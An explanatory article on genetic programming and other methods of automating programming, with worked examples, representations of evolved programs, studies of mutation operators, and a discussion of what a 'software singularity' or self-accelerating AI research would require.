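# Genetic programming, automated software development and the idea of a software singularity

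## What genetic programming is and what a software singularity would be

In genetic programming (GP), a computer writes programs through trial and selection. It starts with random programs, runs each on a set of tests, and breeds new programs from those that did best. It then runs the new programs on the same tests and repeats the cycle. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave the method its present form in the early 1990s. Some of the researchers who developed it expected it to take over much of human programmers' work.

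That expectation often comes with a larger idea. If software can write software, it might also write programs that are better at writing software, and progress might start to reinforce itself. Some people call that point a singularity.

### Programs, specifications and tests

A program is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. In *Genetic Programming*, McDermott and O’Reilly (2012) define the term broadly to include any data structure that a computer can execute, either directly or with the help of other software that translates it. By that definition, the formula x + 1 is a program that returns 4 when given 3.

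A specification defines what a program should do. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University list several forms, including a logical formula, an existing program whose behaviour the new one must match, and a set of inputs paired with outputs. A description in ordinary words can also serve, but it is much easier to misunderstand. Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification, by any method. In *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh write that this is hard because users express their intent ambiguously and the number of possible programs is typically enormous.

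In GP, the specification is usually a set of test cases, each pairing an input with the output that a correct program must give. For a program that sorts numbers, one test case is the input "3, 1, 2" with the output "1, 2, 3".

Test cases specify a program's behaviour only at the inputs they contain. Suppose a user wants a formula and supplies three test cases, in which −1 should give 1, 0 should give 1, and 1 should give 3. Both x² + x + 1 and x³ + x² + 1 pass all three. At 0.5, however, the first gives 1.75 and the second gives 1.375, and the user cannot tell from the test results which formula is the intended one. More test cases would rule out more wrong formulas, but no finite number of them rules out every one.

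The last piece is the fitness function, which scores each candidate program, usually from its results on the test cases. A common choice is to add up how far the program's answers are from the correct ones, so lower scores are better. This graded score separates programs that are nearly right from those that are far off. A pass-or-fail score would rate nearly all random programs the same, because they almost never get everything right.

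### The genetic programming loop

The user has work to do before a run begins. Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, list five decisions: the inputs and constants that programs may use, the operations that may combine them, the fitness function, settings such as the size of the population, and the rule for stopping. From there the computer goes on alone:

1. **Random population.** Build a set of programs by combining the permitted ingredients at random.
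2. **Scoring.** Run every program on the test cases and work out its fitness.
3. **Selection.** Draw parents by lottery, with better odds for programs with better scores.
4. **Crossover and mutation.** Make new programs from the parents. Crossover exchanges parts between two parents. Mutation replaces a part of one parent with new random material. A few parents go through as plain copies.
5. **Repetition.** Put the new programs in place of the old ones, which completes one generation, and go back to scoring.
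6. **Stopping.** End the run when a program scores well enough or the permitted generations run out, and hand over the best program found at any point.

Step 3 uses a lottery because even a poor program can contain a useful part that better ones lack. As a result, the worst program may be selected over the best.

None of these steps is specific to a particular problem, so the same loop can evolve a formula, an electrical circuit or a robot controller. The information about the task comes from the user's decisions. In Koza and Poli's example of a robot that has to mop a floor, the user must tell the system that the robot can move, turn and swish the mop, and must supply a measure of how well the floor is mopped. GP therefore automates the search for a program, but people still have to specify what they want and choose the building blocks.

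### A small run worked by hand

Koza and Poli illustrate the loop with a run small enough to check on paper. The goal is a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for every x between −1 and 1. Programs are built from x, constants between −5 and 5, and the four operations of arithmetic. Division returns 1 whenever the divisor is zero, so no random program can crash. The fitness function measures the area between the candidate's curve and the target curve, and the run stops once a program brings that area below 0.01.

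The population has only four members. GP stores each one as a tree, which can be evaluated from the bottom up. Program A adds x and 1, then subtracts 0 from the result.

```
     A              B

     -              +
    / \            / \
   +   0          1   *
  / \                / \
 x   1              x   x

   x + 1          x² + 1

     C              D

     +              *
    / \            / \
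   2   0          x   -
                     / \
                   -1   -2

     2              x
```

These programs are clumsy. A subtracts zero, and D multiplies x by −1 − (−2), which equals 1. Random construction produces a lot of redundant code like this.

In practice, a computer estimates the area from a number of points. The last column below is the sum of the errors over 21 test cases, which are the values of x from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both measures rank the four programs in the same order.

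| Program | Formula | Gap between target and formula | Area of error | Sum of errors at 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x + 1 | x² | 0.67 | 7.7 |
| B | x² + 1 | x | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| C | 2 | x² + x − 1 | 1.70 | 17.98 |
| D | x | x² + 1 | 2.67 | 28.7 |

(Koza and Poli print 1.67 for program C. The integral comes to 1.70, and nothing in the run depends on the difference.)

Program A fits the target best, although it is a straight line and the target is a curve. The next step is to draw parents for the new programs. The tutorial assumes a convenient set of draws in which each of the three ways of making a new program is used.

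The computer copies A unchanged into the next generation. It mutates C by replacing the constant 2 with a randomly generated expression, x divided by x. The mutated program always returns 1 instead of 2, which reduces its area of error from 1.70 to 1.00.

A and B then become the parents in a crossover. The computer picks a random point in each tree, shown in brackets below, and swaps everything from that point down.

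```
   parent A        parent B          child

      -               +                +
     / \             / \              / \
   [+]  0           1   *            1   *
   / \                 / \              / \
  x   1              [x]  x           [+]  x
                                      / \
                                     x   1

    x + 1           x² + 1        1 + (x + 1)·x
```

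The formula 1 + (x + 1)·x expands to x² + x + 1, so the error is zero and the run ends after one generation. The swap also produces a second child, x − 0, which simplifies to x, the formula of program D. D had no offspring because the run selected the fit program A twice and did not select D, according to *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a web page on the same run.

The crossover worked because it combined B's squared term with A's plain x, and each parent lacked the other's term. Genetic programming uses crossover in the hope of combining partial solutions that arise separately.

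For the swap, the computer could cut each parent at any of five points, which makes 25 possible pairs of cuts, and 7 of the 25 yield a correct formula in one child or the other. The odds are this high because the example is so small. Koza and Poli call it contrived and its quick success atypical. They write that real runs use populations of thousands or millions, with crossover producing about 90% of the new programs, copying about 8% and mutation about 1%.

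### Two senses of "software singularity"

"Software singularity" is not a standard technical term. In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how, in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with such a point to two thousand years of world population, and the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word in 1983 and 1993 for the moment when machines more intelligent than people would take technology beyond human understanding.

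Popular writing about GP used the word "singularity" early and loosely. Hackaday's *Genetic algorithms become programmers themselves* (2013) describes a hobbyist who evolved programs in a deliberately minimal programming language, and credits him with "bringing us one step closer to the Singularity". The nearest established term is "software intelligence explosion", which the research nonprofit Forethought uses in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to mean AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software while the hardware stays the same.

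The term "software singularity" covers two claims. In the weak sense, it is the point at which software writes most software, and writes it better than people do. Some GP researchers forecast roughly this. In *Darwinian Software Engineering*, Sipper quotes a prediction he made with Orlov in 2010 that within about fifty years, programming by evolution would be "not merely possible but indeed prevalent".

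In the strong sense of a software singularity, each improvement in the software brings the next one sooner, with no need for more researchers or computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and distinguish it from the automation of research, which people often confuse with it. Enthusiasts think this progress could go very far. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told Der Spiegel (2026), "The only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power."

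The weak sense has recently become much more plausible because of large language models, rather than the methods GP's founders used. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that its developers have trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, including program code. It can write a program from a request in ordinary words. If its users also let it run code and read the results, it can test its programs and correct the mistakes.

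*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's newly added code as of May 2026. AI companies are a small and unusual part of the software industry, and a share of code measures only quantity. Still, the weak sense describes something that is now at least partly happening.

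A software singularity in the strong sense may not follow soon. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this may not happen if each improvement takes more effort than the last, or if the work has to wait for something that better software does not supply, such as computing power or data. Writing code is also only one part of improving software. Anthropic reports that its staff still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust, and that AI able to design its own successor unaided is "not there yet".

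Feedback alone is not enough to produce runaway growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office photocopier. It sped up research a little, including research on photocopiers, by sparing researchers trips to the library, but this feedback loop died out almost at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI, arguing that better systems may not help with the research tasks that limit progress, and that more research may not yield better systems.

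Research that speeds itself up can level off or accelerate without limit, depending on how much each improvement adds. Suppose one improvement makes research 50% faster, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on, with each gain half the last. Even with endless improvements, research levels off at about 2.4 times its original speed. Now suppose every improvement adds 50% and takes the same amount of work. If the first takes a year, the second takes eight months, and the infinite series takes three years in total. Software could be writing all the code in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring how much each improvement speeds up the next, rather than how much of the code software writes.

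The two senses need different evidence. The weak sense depends on what GP and its successors can write, how good the results are, and whether more computing power would overcome the obstacles they meet. The strong sense also depends on whether better software makes the next improvement come sooner, even as improvements get harder to find. No amount of machine-written code can settle that question.

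## Seventy years of attempts to automate programming

Programmers have been trying to automate their work since the 1940s. Their methods differ in what the user must supply and how the machine finds a program. Each worked well up to some limit, and the earliest worked so well that people stopped thinking of it as automation.

### Compilers

The first programmers punched their instructions into paper tape. In the 1940s Saul Gorn, who worked at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, wrote a paper called "Is Automatic Programming Feasible?" and answered that it was. In his system, the programmer would write a short code such as CLA and the computer would punch the matching holes. Programmers now call such a system an assembler.

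The name then came to be used for compilers, which translate languages such as Fortran into machine instructions. *Teach Your Computer to Program Itself* (Buontempo, 2021) quotes Mildred Koss, who programmed the early UNIVAC computer and used "automatic programming" for "programs designed to operate on or produce other programs". A Fortran programmer could write Y = A*X + B, and the compiler would work out which numbers to fetch and where to store the result. The programmer still supplied the whole method, which the compiler translated by fixed rules.

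IBM's 1954 preliminary report on Fortran forecast that the language would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Compilers removed much tedious work, but people used the time they saved to write larger programs, which also had bugs.

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned US missile shield. As part of that argument, he wrote that automatic programming "always has been a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. If a specification describes how to compute the answer, writing it is already programming. If it describes only what the answer must be, the machine has to find a method, and Parnas expected the resulting programs to be woefully slow.

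Researchers after the compiler pioneers took on this harder case.

### Programs extracted from proofs

In deductive synthesis, the user writes the specification as a logical formula and the computer looks for a proof. Cordell Green set out the idea in 1969 at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). In the general form given by Manna and Waldinger (1978) in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, the computer must prove that for every input *a* that meets a condition P(*a*), there is some output *z* such that R(*a*, *z*) holds, where R is the relation the user wants between input and output.

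For the whole-number square root of *n*, P requires *n* to be a non-negative whole number, and R requires *z* to be a whole number with *z*² ≤ *n* < (*z* + 1)². If *n* is 10, *z* must be 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The formula specifies the answer but not how to calculate it. The method has to come from the proof, which must be constructive, meaning that it shows how to obtain the output as well as that one exists.

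Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, work through a small case, a program that checks whether a number *n* is less than or equal to every item in a list. The specification requires the answer "true" exactly when *n* ≤ *x* for every *x* in the list. The proof deals with the empty list first, then with longer lists:

- **Empty list.** No item can be smaller than *n*, so the answer is true.
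- **Longer list.** Call the first item *h* and the rest of the list *t*, and assume that the program already gives the right answer for *t*. If *n* ≤ *h*, the answer for the whole list is the same as the answer for *t*. Otherwise it is false.

Each part of the proof supplies one line of the program, in which "h :: t" stands for a list that starts with h and continues with t:

```
lesall(n, [])      =  true
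lesall(n, h :: t)  =  if n <= h then lesall(n, t) else false
```

The choice between two cases in the proof became an "if" in the program. The assumption about the shorter list became a call from the program to itself, which is how this kind of program repeats a step. Since the program comes directly from a proof, it needs no testing against the specification.

Green's theorem prover, QA3, wrote a program that puts two numbers in order. His specification already defined the output as the same pair if the numbers were in order and the reversed pair if not, so QA3 had little left to find. Sorting a list of any length was harder. Green supplied a ready-made routine for merging one item into a sorted list, along with the assumption about shorter lists that the proof needed, but QA3 still failed to write the program in a reasonable time. It succeeded only after the problem was reformulated with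 different axioms (the statements from which a proof starts), so choosing the axioms had become part of the programming.

An early SRI proposal, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, called it "inevitable" that computers would eventually take over the design of algorithms. It also called the performance of earlier work disappointing and partly blamed weak theorem provers. According to Manna and Waldinger, the early provers handled mathematical induction badly, and without induction they could hardly produce programs that repeat a step. Later provers could do induction but could no longer prove that something exists, which made them useless for synthesis. Manna and Waldinger designed a logic that combined both abilities, but in 1978 they had not yet built a system that used it. *Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1979) describes their working system, DEDALUS, which instead used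 rules to rewrite the specification step by step until it became a program.

The other obstacle was writing the specification, and better provers would not have removed it. Suppose a user specifies sorting by requiring only that the output be in increasing order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets that requirement, so the user must also require that the output contain exactly the items of the input. Sorting needs only these two conditions, but a payroll system has thousands of rules and exceptions, and a single mistake in the specification yields a program that provably does the wrong thing. Arnania and colleagues judge that such specifications are often at least as hard to write as the code itself. Parnas thought the missile shield was an even worse case, because nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification.

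Deductive synthesis did find uses where people guided the proof and errors had serious consequences. Douglas Smith's KIDS system, from the Kestrel Institute in California, let a user pick a design strategy such as divide and conquer, then refined the specification in steps that preserved its meaning. Users applied it to transport scheduling. Coq, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them, can turn a finished proof into working code. Researchers used it to build CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that compiled programs keep the meaning of their source code.

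### Programs from examples

Examples are much easier to supply than logical formulas. In 1977 Phillip Summers published a method that built programs in the language LISP from a handful of inputs and outputs. For instance, a user could give it these three pairs:

```
(A)      ->  ((A))
(A B)    ->  ((A) (B))
(A B C)  ->  ((A) (B) (C))
```

Each output starts with the input's first item, in a list of its own, followed by the correct output for the remaining items. Summers's method compared each example with the next to find such regularities, then turned them into a program that calls itself. It needed examples that formed a regular series. Its programs could rearrange a list but not compare the items, so it could not produce a sorting program.

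Inductive logic programming, which developed in the 1980s and 1990s, added background knowledge. Given facts about who is whose parent and some examples of grandparents, such a system can find the rule that a grandparent is a parent of a parent. One system, GOLEM, found the sorting method quicksort from examples and suitable background knowledge. Progress on programs that call themselves, as quicksort does, then slowed, and many of the researchers turned to finding patterns in data.

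The attempt that succeeded and became widely used had a narrower aim. Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, fills in a column of text from one or two examples. If a column holds full names and the user types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", Excel offers to shorten the other names in the same way. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft designed the method, which writes a program from the user's examples, though most users don't know this.

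Flash Fill works because it searches a small language designed for cutting out and joining pieces of text. There are 10 billion possible five-step programs if each step can be any of 100 operations, but only 100,000 if there are 10 operations to choose from. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, note that using a language able to express every possible computation makes the search drastically larger.

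The small language also lets Flash Fill solve a problem in pieces. The output "A. Lovelace" has three parts:

- The "A" could be a fixed letter, the first character of the name or its first capital.
- The full stop and space are fixed text.
- "Lovelace" could be fixed text, the second word or the last word.

That makes nine possible programs. A second example, "G. Hopper" for "Grace Hopper", rules out the fixed letter and the fixed surname, leaving four. Flash Fill can store the options for each part separately, without listing every combination. With ten parts and three options for each, it would store 30 options instead of 59,049 programs.

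The four remaining programs agree on every ordinary two-word name but not on "Grace Brewster Hopper", where "second word" gives "G. Brewster". Flash Fill has to choose between them, so it ranks the programs by how likely people are to want them, and the user can correct a wrong choice with one more example. This works because mistakes are easy to see and the task is small. It would not work for a program whose users could not check the results by eye, or for a task outside the small language.

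### Solvers, sketches and neural guidance

Another way to shrink the search is to let a programmer write part of the program. In sketching, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed in the 2000s, the programmer leaves holes in the code and supplies either a slow but correct program for the finished code to match or a set of conditions for it to meet. A solver, a general program for finding values that satisfy logical constraints, then fills the holes.

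Suppose the correct program computes 3 × (x + 2), and the sketch is □ × x + □. The solver starts with the input 0. The correct output is 6, so the second hole must hold 6, and the solver might put 0 in the first. A checker then looks for an input on which this candidate fails. It finds 1, for which the correct output is 9 but the candidate gives 6. With that input added, the only solution is 3 × x + 6. The checker finds no more failures, so the search ends. Each failed candidate adds a test case that rules out many other candidates, so the solver usually needs only a few rounds.

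In 2013 a group of researchers gave such problems a standard form, syntax-guided synthesis. The user supplies a logical condition and a grammar that defines which programs are allowed, and any solver that accepts the format can attempt the problem. These methods suit short, intricate pieces of code. Buontempo gives the example of Souper, which finds improvements a compiler has missed. As programs grow, the constraints soon become too large to solve. The user also has to write the condition and know roughly what the answer looks like.

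DeepCoder, which researchers from Microsoft and the University of Cambridge presented in 2016, used a neural network to guide its search for programs. The researchers generated many small programs at random, ran them, and trained the network to predict from inputs and outputs which operations a program contained. On a new problem, the search tried the likely operations first, which made it roughly ten times faster. The programs were only a few operations long and in a language made for the purpose. But the network had learned something about programming from examples, while earlier systems had only the knowledge their designers put in.

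### The evolutionary line

In a 1948 report published only after his death, Alan Turing mentioned evolution as a way of finding programs. Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing* quotes Turing's description of a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, "the criterion being survival value".

Richard Friedberg tried something close to this at IBM in the summer of 1957. The Harvard Crimson reported that he used an IBM 704 to simulate a computer of his own design, "Herman", connected to a "teacher" and a "learner". He argued that people must either reduce a skill to a science exact enough to tell a machine how to do it, or build a machine that does not need to be told how.

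Herman's programs had 64 instructions, and the tasks were very simple. One was to take two bits and output 1 only if both were 1. After each run, the teacher judged only whether the result was right. Each location in the program could hold different instructions, and the learner came to favour the one that Friedberg had found "most often associated with a successful result".

The machine solved some of these tasks, but Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that it took about 1,000 times longer than it would have taken to draw complete programs at random until one worked.

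Minsky gave two reasons. First, the learner changed one instruction at a time, and most such changes had either no effect or a very large one, so nothing showed whether the search was getting closer. Second, Friedberg's scoring gave credit to single instructions, although instructions work in groups. An instruction that copies a bit to a location is useful only if another instruction later reads that location, so its average record across many programs reveals little about its worth. Minsky thought credit should go to groups of instructions that do a job together.

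A follow-up paper, *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959), changed how the machine generated and scored programs and gave it some useful instructions to start from. The machine then did only a little worse than chance. The three researchers were encouraged that machines with the scoring did better than similar machines without it. But Minsky thought the changes had only made the search more random, bringing its results closer to chance, and he wanted to see it beat chance before anyone called it learning.

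Splitting a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty did help, and it involved no scoring of instructions. If each of two parts takes 100,000 random attempts, solving both at once takes about 10 billion, while solving one and then the other takes about 200,000.

Lawrence Fogel conceived what he called evolutionary programming in 1960. According to the San Diego Reader's *Desperately Seeking Blondie*, the computers of the time were too slow to do much with it. Fogel evolved finite-state machines, which are tables of rules for moving between a fixed number of states. He mutated the tables and scored them on how well they predicted the next symbol in a sequence. Finite-state machines can represent only a limited class of programs.

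In 1985 Nichael Cramer used crossover on programs represented as trees, so that every exchange produced a program that could run. His system evolved simple programs for multiplying two numbers. Koza turned this approach into a general method, and his 1992 book *Genetic Programming* applied one loop to dozens of problems from different fields. At least in principle, the method avoided two of Friedberg's difficulties by using graded scores and passing on whole branches, in line with Minsky's advice about groups of instructions.

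Even a simple task can need a lot of preparation. Buontempo used Koza's method on FizzBuzz, a standard interview question that asks for a program to list the numbers from 1 to 100, replacing multiples of three with "Fizz", multiples of five with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". She supplied eight tests, the three words and ready-made checks for divisibility by 3, 5 and 15. With a population of 4,000 and a limit of 75 generations, the run produced a correct program, a tangled tree with 81 nodes. This took her considerably longer than writing the program by hand, and she could not get the system to find the numbers 3, 5 and 15 itself.

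### Language models trained on code

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, the language model behind the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Hernandez and colleagues report that it had about 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and was trained on 159 gigabytes of code from 54 million public GitHub repositories. Codex writes a program directly from the request, without searching for a proof or testing candidate programs.

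The first change was in how programs are specified. In one of the benchmark tasks that Hernandez and colleagues use, a program must return the middle character of a piece of text, or the middle two if the length is even. That description is enough for a language model. A logical formula for the same task would have to define length, position and evenness, and a system given only examples would have to work out that even lengths are a separate case.

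Codex also drew on public code showing how thousands of programmers had handled similar requests, whereas deductive systems relied on axioms and Flash Fill on a small language. OpenAI tested Codex on 164 short programming problems, and its first attempt was correct on 28.8% of them. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model trained mainly on ordinary text, solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2%.

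This knowledge also lets the model work from a description in ordinary words, which leaves a great deal out. If someone requests a list of customers sorted by name, the model can fill in the alphabetical order and the usual treatment of capital letters, because most existing code does it that way. However, the model may fill a gap with something common but wrong for this user, and it offers no proof that its choice is right. Hernandez and colleagues would choose a language model wherever a detailed description is available, but they think genetic programming suits cases where tests are the main guide.

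The SRI proposal was therefore broadly right that computers would take over much of the design of algorithms, but wrong about what was missing. It sought stronger methods of reasoning and a more natural way of stating problems. It could not have anticipated that the second would come from a vast public stock of finished programs, which did not exist at the time.

Parnas's remark held true for about 35 years. Until 2021, the widely used tools were either higher-level languages or, like Flash Fill, confined to a narrow task. Language models are different because a request in English need not contain the method. His complaint about specifications has lasted better. He observed that people often cannot decide what a system should do until they have played with it. A language model cannot make those decisions for them, but it can produce a version to try within minutes, so they can change their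 minds without wasting much work.

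## How programs are represented and changed, and why most changes break them

Unlike a language model, GP starts with no knowledge of existing programs, so it depends on some of its random changes being improvements. How often a change improves a program depends partly on how the computer stores the program and on the operations that alter it.

### Five forms of program

Random edits usually break ordinary program text. A Python program with one bracket missing will not run, and if most of the population fails this way, selection has few working programs to compare. GP systems therefore store programs in forms that still run after they are changed. The examples below show the formula x² + 1 in the five main forms.

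Koza's standard form is the tree. Written as text, with each operation in front of the values it applies to, it looks like this:

```
(+ (* x x)
   1)
```

Crossover and mutation cannot produce invalid syntax, because the brackets still match when any branch replaces any other. But branches can be swapped this freely only if every operation accepts every value. A branch that returns "true", for example, cannot replace one that returns a number. McDermott and O'Reilly describe a common remedy, strongly typed GP, in which each operation has fixed input and output types and crossover swaps only branches whose types match.

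Linear GP stores a list of instructions that read and write a few memory cells, or registers:

```
r1 = x * x
r1 = r1 + 1
```

Each instruction is complete in itself, so the list still runs after the computer inserts, deletes or reorders lines. The list also runs fast because it resembles the code that processors execute. *Improving a Parallel C++ Intel AVX-512 SIMD Linear Genetic Programming Interpreter* (Langdon, 2025) reports a fourfold speedup from processor instructions that handle many values at once.

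Cartesian GP stores a graph as a fixed-length list of numbers. Each group of three describes one node, giving the sources of its two inputs and then its operation. Below, input 0 is x, input 1 is the constant 1, and symbols replace the operation numbers:

```
genes:   0 0 *            2 1 +
nodes:   node 2 = x * x   node 3 = node 2 + 1
```

A node can take its inputs only from lower-numbered nodes, so no change can create a circular definition. Several nodes can use the same result, which a tree would have to recompute for each use. Nodes that do not contribute to the output stay in the list as inactive code.

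Grammar-guided GP builds every program from the rules of a language. In one version, grammatical evolution, a list of numbers chooses which rule to apply next:

```
E  ->  E + E (0)  |  E * E (1)  |  x (2)  |  1 (3)
0 1 2 2 3
```

Starting from E, each number determines what replaces the leftmost remaining E. The list gives E + E, then E * E + E, then x * E + E, then x * x + E and finally x * x + 1. The rules can describe a real language such as Python and keep numbers, text and true-or-false values apart, which prevents syntax errors and type errors. However, changing the second number from 1 to 2 produces x + x, because the third number now replaces the E after the plus sign and the last two numbers are unused.

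Push is a language that Lee Spector designed for evolution. It keeps a separate stack, or pile, of values for each type of data:

```
x x INTEGER.*
1 INTEGER.+
```

The first line puts x on the integer stack twice, then replaces both copies with their product. The second line puts 1 on top and replaces the two values with their sum. If the stacks hold too few values of the right type for an instruction, the computer skips it, so type errors and missing inputs cannot stop a program. Code waiting to run has its own stack, and instructions that act on this stack provide loops and conditions.

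Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf (2021), in *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms*, surveyed 54 papers that used a shared set of beginners' programming problems. They counted 37 papers on stack-based GP (mostly with Push), 12 on grammar-guided GP and 5 on linear GP.

These forms ensure that a changed program still runs, but not that it is correct. For example, replacing the 1 in x² + 1 with x is allowed in all of them but gives the wrong formula.

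### Crossover and mutation

The branch swap and the random branch replacement in Koza and Poli's small run are called subtree crossover and subtree mutation. Both treat the parts of a program unequally. In a tree of two-input operations, just over half the nodes are leaves, so many cuts move a single symbol, while a cut near the top replaces almost everything. Helmuth, Spector and colleagues (2016) wanted operators that gave every part the same chance of reaching the child. Recent Push systems therefore store each program as a flat list of genes, each holding an instruction or a constant, with markers that show where blocks of code end.

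A flat list also allows a simpler kind of mutation. Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2018), in *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion*, introduced an operator known as UMAD, which makes a child from one parent in two passes:

1. **Addition.** For each gene, insert a random new gene just before or after it with a probability of 9%.
2. **Deletion.** Go through the longer list and delete each gene with a probability of 8.26%.

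The average program length stays constant if the deletion rate is *a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the addition rate. When *a* is 0.09, a parent with 100 genes grows to about 109 and then loses about 9.

Because UMAD adds and deletes genes in different places, it can reach a given program in more ways. Suppose the parent is ABC, the goal is ADC, and a program that loses A or C would not survive. An operator that only replaces genes has to swap B for D in one step. UMAD can also go through AC, ABDC or ADBC, and one of those may be easier to reach or may score better than its parent.

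Helmuth and colleagues tested UMAD on 25 of the beginners' problems, with 100 runs per problem and 1,000 programs in each population. They compared it with the mixture of crossover and low-rate mutation they had used before, and with ordinary replacement at a 9% rate. The table shows how many runs solved each of five problems, which included passing test cases not used during the run.

| Task | Older mixture | Replacement at 9% | UMAD |
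|---|---|---|---|
| Average a list of numbers | 43 | 82 | 88 |
| Find the position of the last zero in a list | 29 | 72 | 62 |
| Print a text with a given number of words per line | 18 | 25 | 61 |
| Print the numbers from a start to an end in given steps | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Print the even square numbers below a limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without crossover, UMAD did significantly better than the older mixture on 9 of the 25 problems and significantly worse on none. Part of the gain came from mutating more. The older mixture changed only about one gene in a hundred, and replacement at 9% also beat it on six problems. The result is some evidence against the idea that GP succeeds by combining partial solutions from two parents, at least on tasks like these.

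No single mutation rate works best for every problem. In *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis*, Ni and Spector (2024) suggest that problems that depend on one clever idea may need many changes at a time, while problems full of small details may need few.

### How fast the number of programs grows

Suppose programs are trees built from four two-input operators (+, −, × and ÷) and two leaf symbols (x and 1). A tree with *n* operations has *n* + 1 leaves, and its number of possible shapes is the Catalan number C(*n*) = (2*n*)! / (*n*! (*n* + 1)!). Each operation can be any of the four operators and each leaf either of the two symbols, so there are C(*n*) × 4ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs with *n* operations.

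| Operations | Shapes | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 42 | 2.8 million |
| 10 | 16,796 | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| 20 | 6.6 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |

A computer that tried a billion programs a second could get through every 10-operation program in ten hours. Trying every 20-operation program would take about 480 billion years, although 20 operations are only a few lines of ordinary code.

The totals overstate how hard the search is, because many programs do the same thing and the search needs to find only one correct program. The 16 one-operation programs compute only 10 different functions. For example, x × 1, 1 × x and x ÷ 1 all return x.

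It is less clear how common correct programs are among longer ones. In a tutorial, Langdon reports that beyond a certain length, the proportion of programs that compute any given function no longer depends on length. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) describes an experiment in which programs had to tell whether the number of 1s in the input was odd or even. The programs were trees of up to 200 nodes, and working programs were rarer among the longer trees. Even if the proportion does level off, it can still be far too small for random search to work.

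### What goes wrong when a program changes

GP does not have to try every program if small changes lead towards better ones. Often they do not. This program averages a list:

```
total = 0
for each x in the list:  total = total + x
answer = total / length of the list
```

For the list 2, 4, 9 it returns 15 ÷ 3 = 5. Suppose crossover copies the last line into a program in which "total" holds the largest number in the list. The line still runs, but it now returns 9 ÷ 3 = 3, which is neither the average nor the largest number. Sexual reproduction usually avoids this problem because matching chromosomes line up before they exchange material, so a gene is replaced by another version of the same gene. Subtree crossover doesn't match pieces of code this way, so the pieces it exchanges may do unrelated jobs.

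A tiny edit can also ruin the whole program. Changing the + in the second line to × keeps the total at zero, so every answer is zero. *Markov Senior* (2024) says the operators should be designed carefully because small changes to a tree can easily have a strong effect on its output.

Ni and Spector write that most mutations on a difficult problem are harmful, and that this causes a problem in systems where each program has its own mutation rate, which evolves along with it. The programs that survive for many generations tend to be those that hardly mutate, so the rates fall towards zero and the search stalls. They propose judging a rate by the largest improvement it has recently produced, so that a rate can do well even if most of its changes are harmful.

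### Changes that have no effect

Many changes don't affect a program's output. For instance, x × 0 is still zero whatever replaces x. Langdon, of University College London, has studied how common such changes are and why they become more common in large programs.

He argues that this happens because computing destroys information. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes in up to 64 bits and returns at most 32. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so the original pair can't be recovered from the result. In a deeply nested program, a change near the bottom affects the answer only if its effect isn't lost in the many such steps that follow.

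Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured the effect on programs for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. He ran GP ten times with 50,000 programs, using the first 20 Fibonacci numbers as test cases. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, with no limit on program size. He took one highly evolved tree from each run, and these trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes.

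As the trees ran, he then replaced the value computed at each node, on every test case, with a random whole number and checked whether the final answer changed. It stayed the same in 99.7% of the 9,743,720 trials. Adding 1 to the value, the smallest possible change, gave almost the same result. Some changes stopped having an effect when the program multiplied by zero. Most of the others stopped at a function that looks up an earlier answer and returns a default if the request is invalid, because an invalid request usually stayed invalid after the change.

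The chance of a disturbance reaching the output fell by 18% to 28% with each extra level of nesting, so 14 to 23 levels reduced it a hundredfold. Langdon concludes that beyond about five to seven levels, the effect of most single changes cannot be seen. Selection then cannot separate good changes from bad ones.

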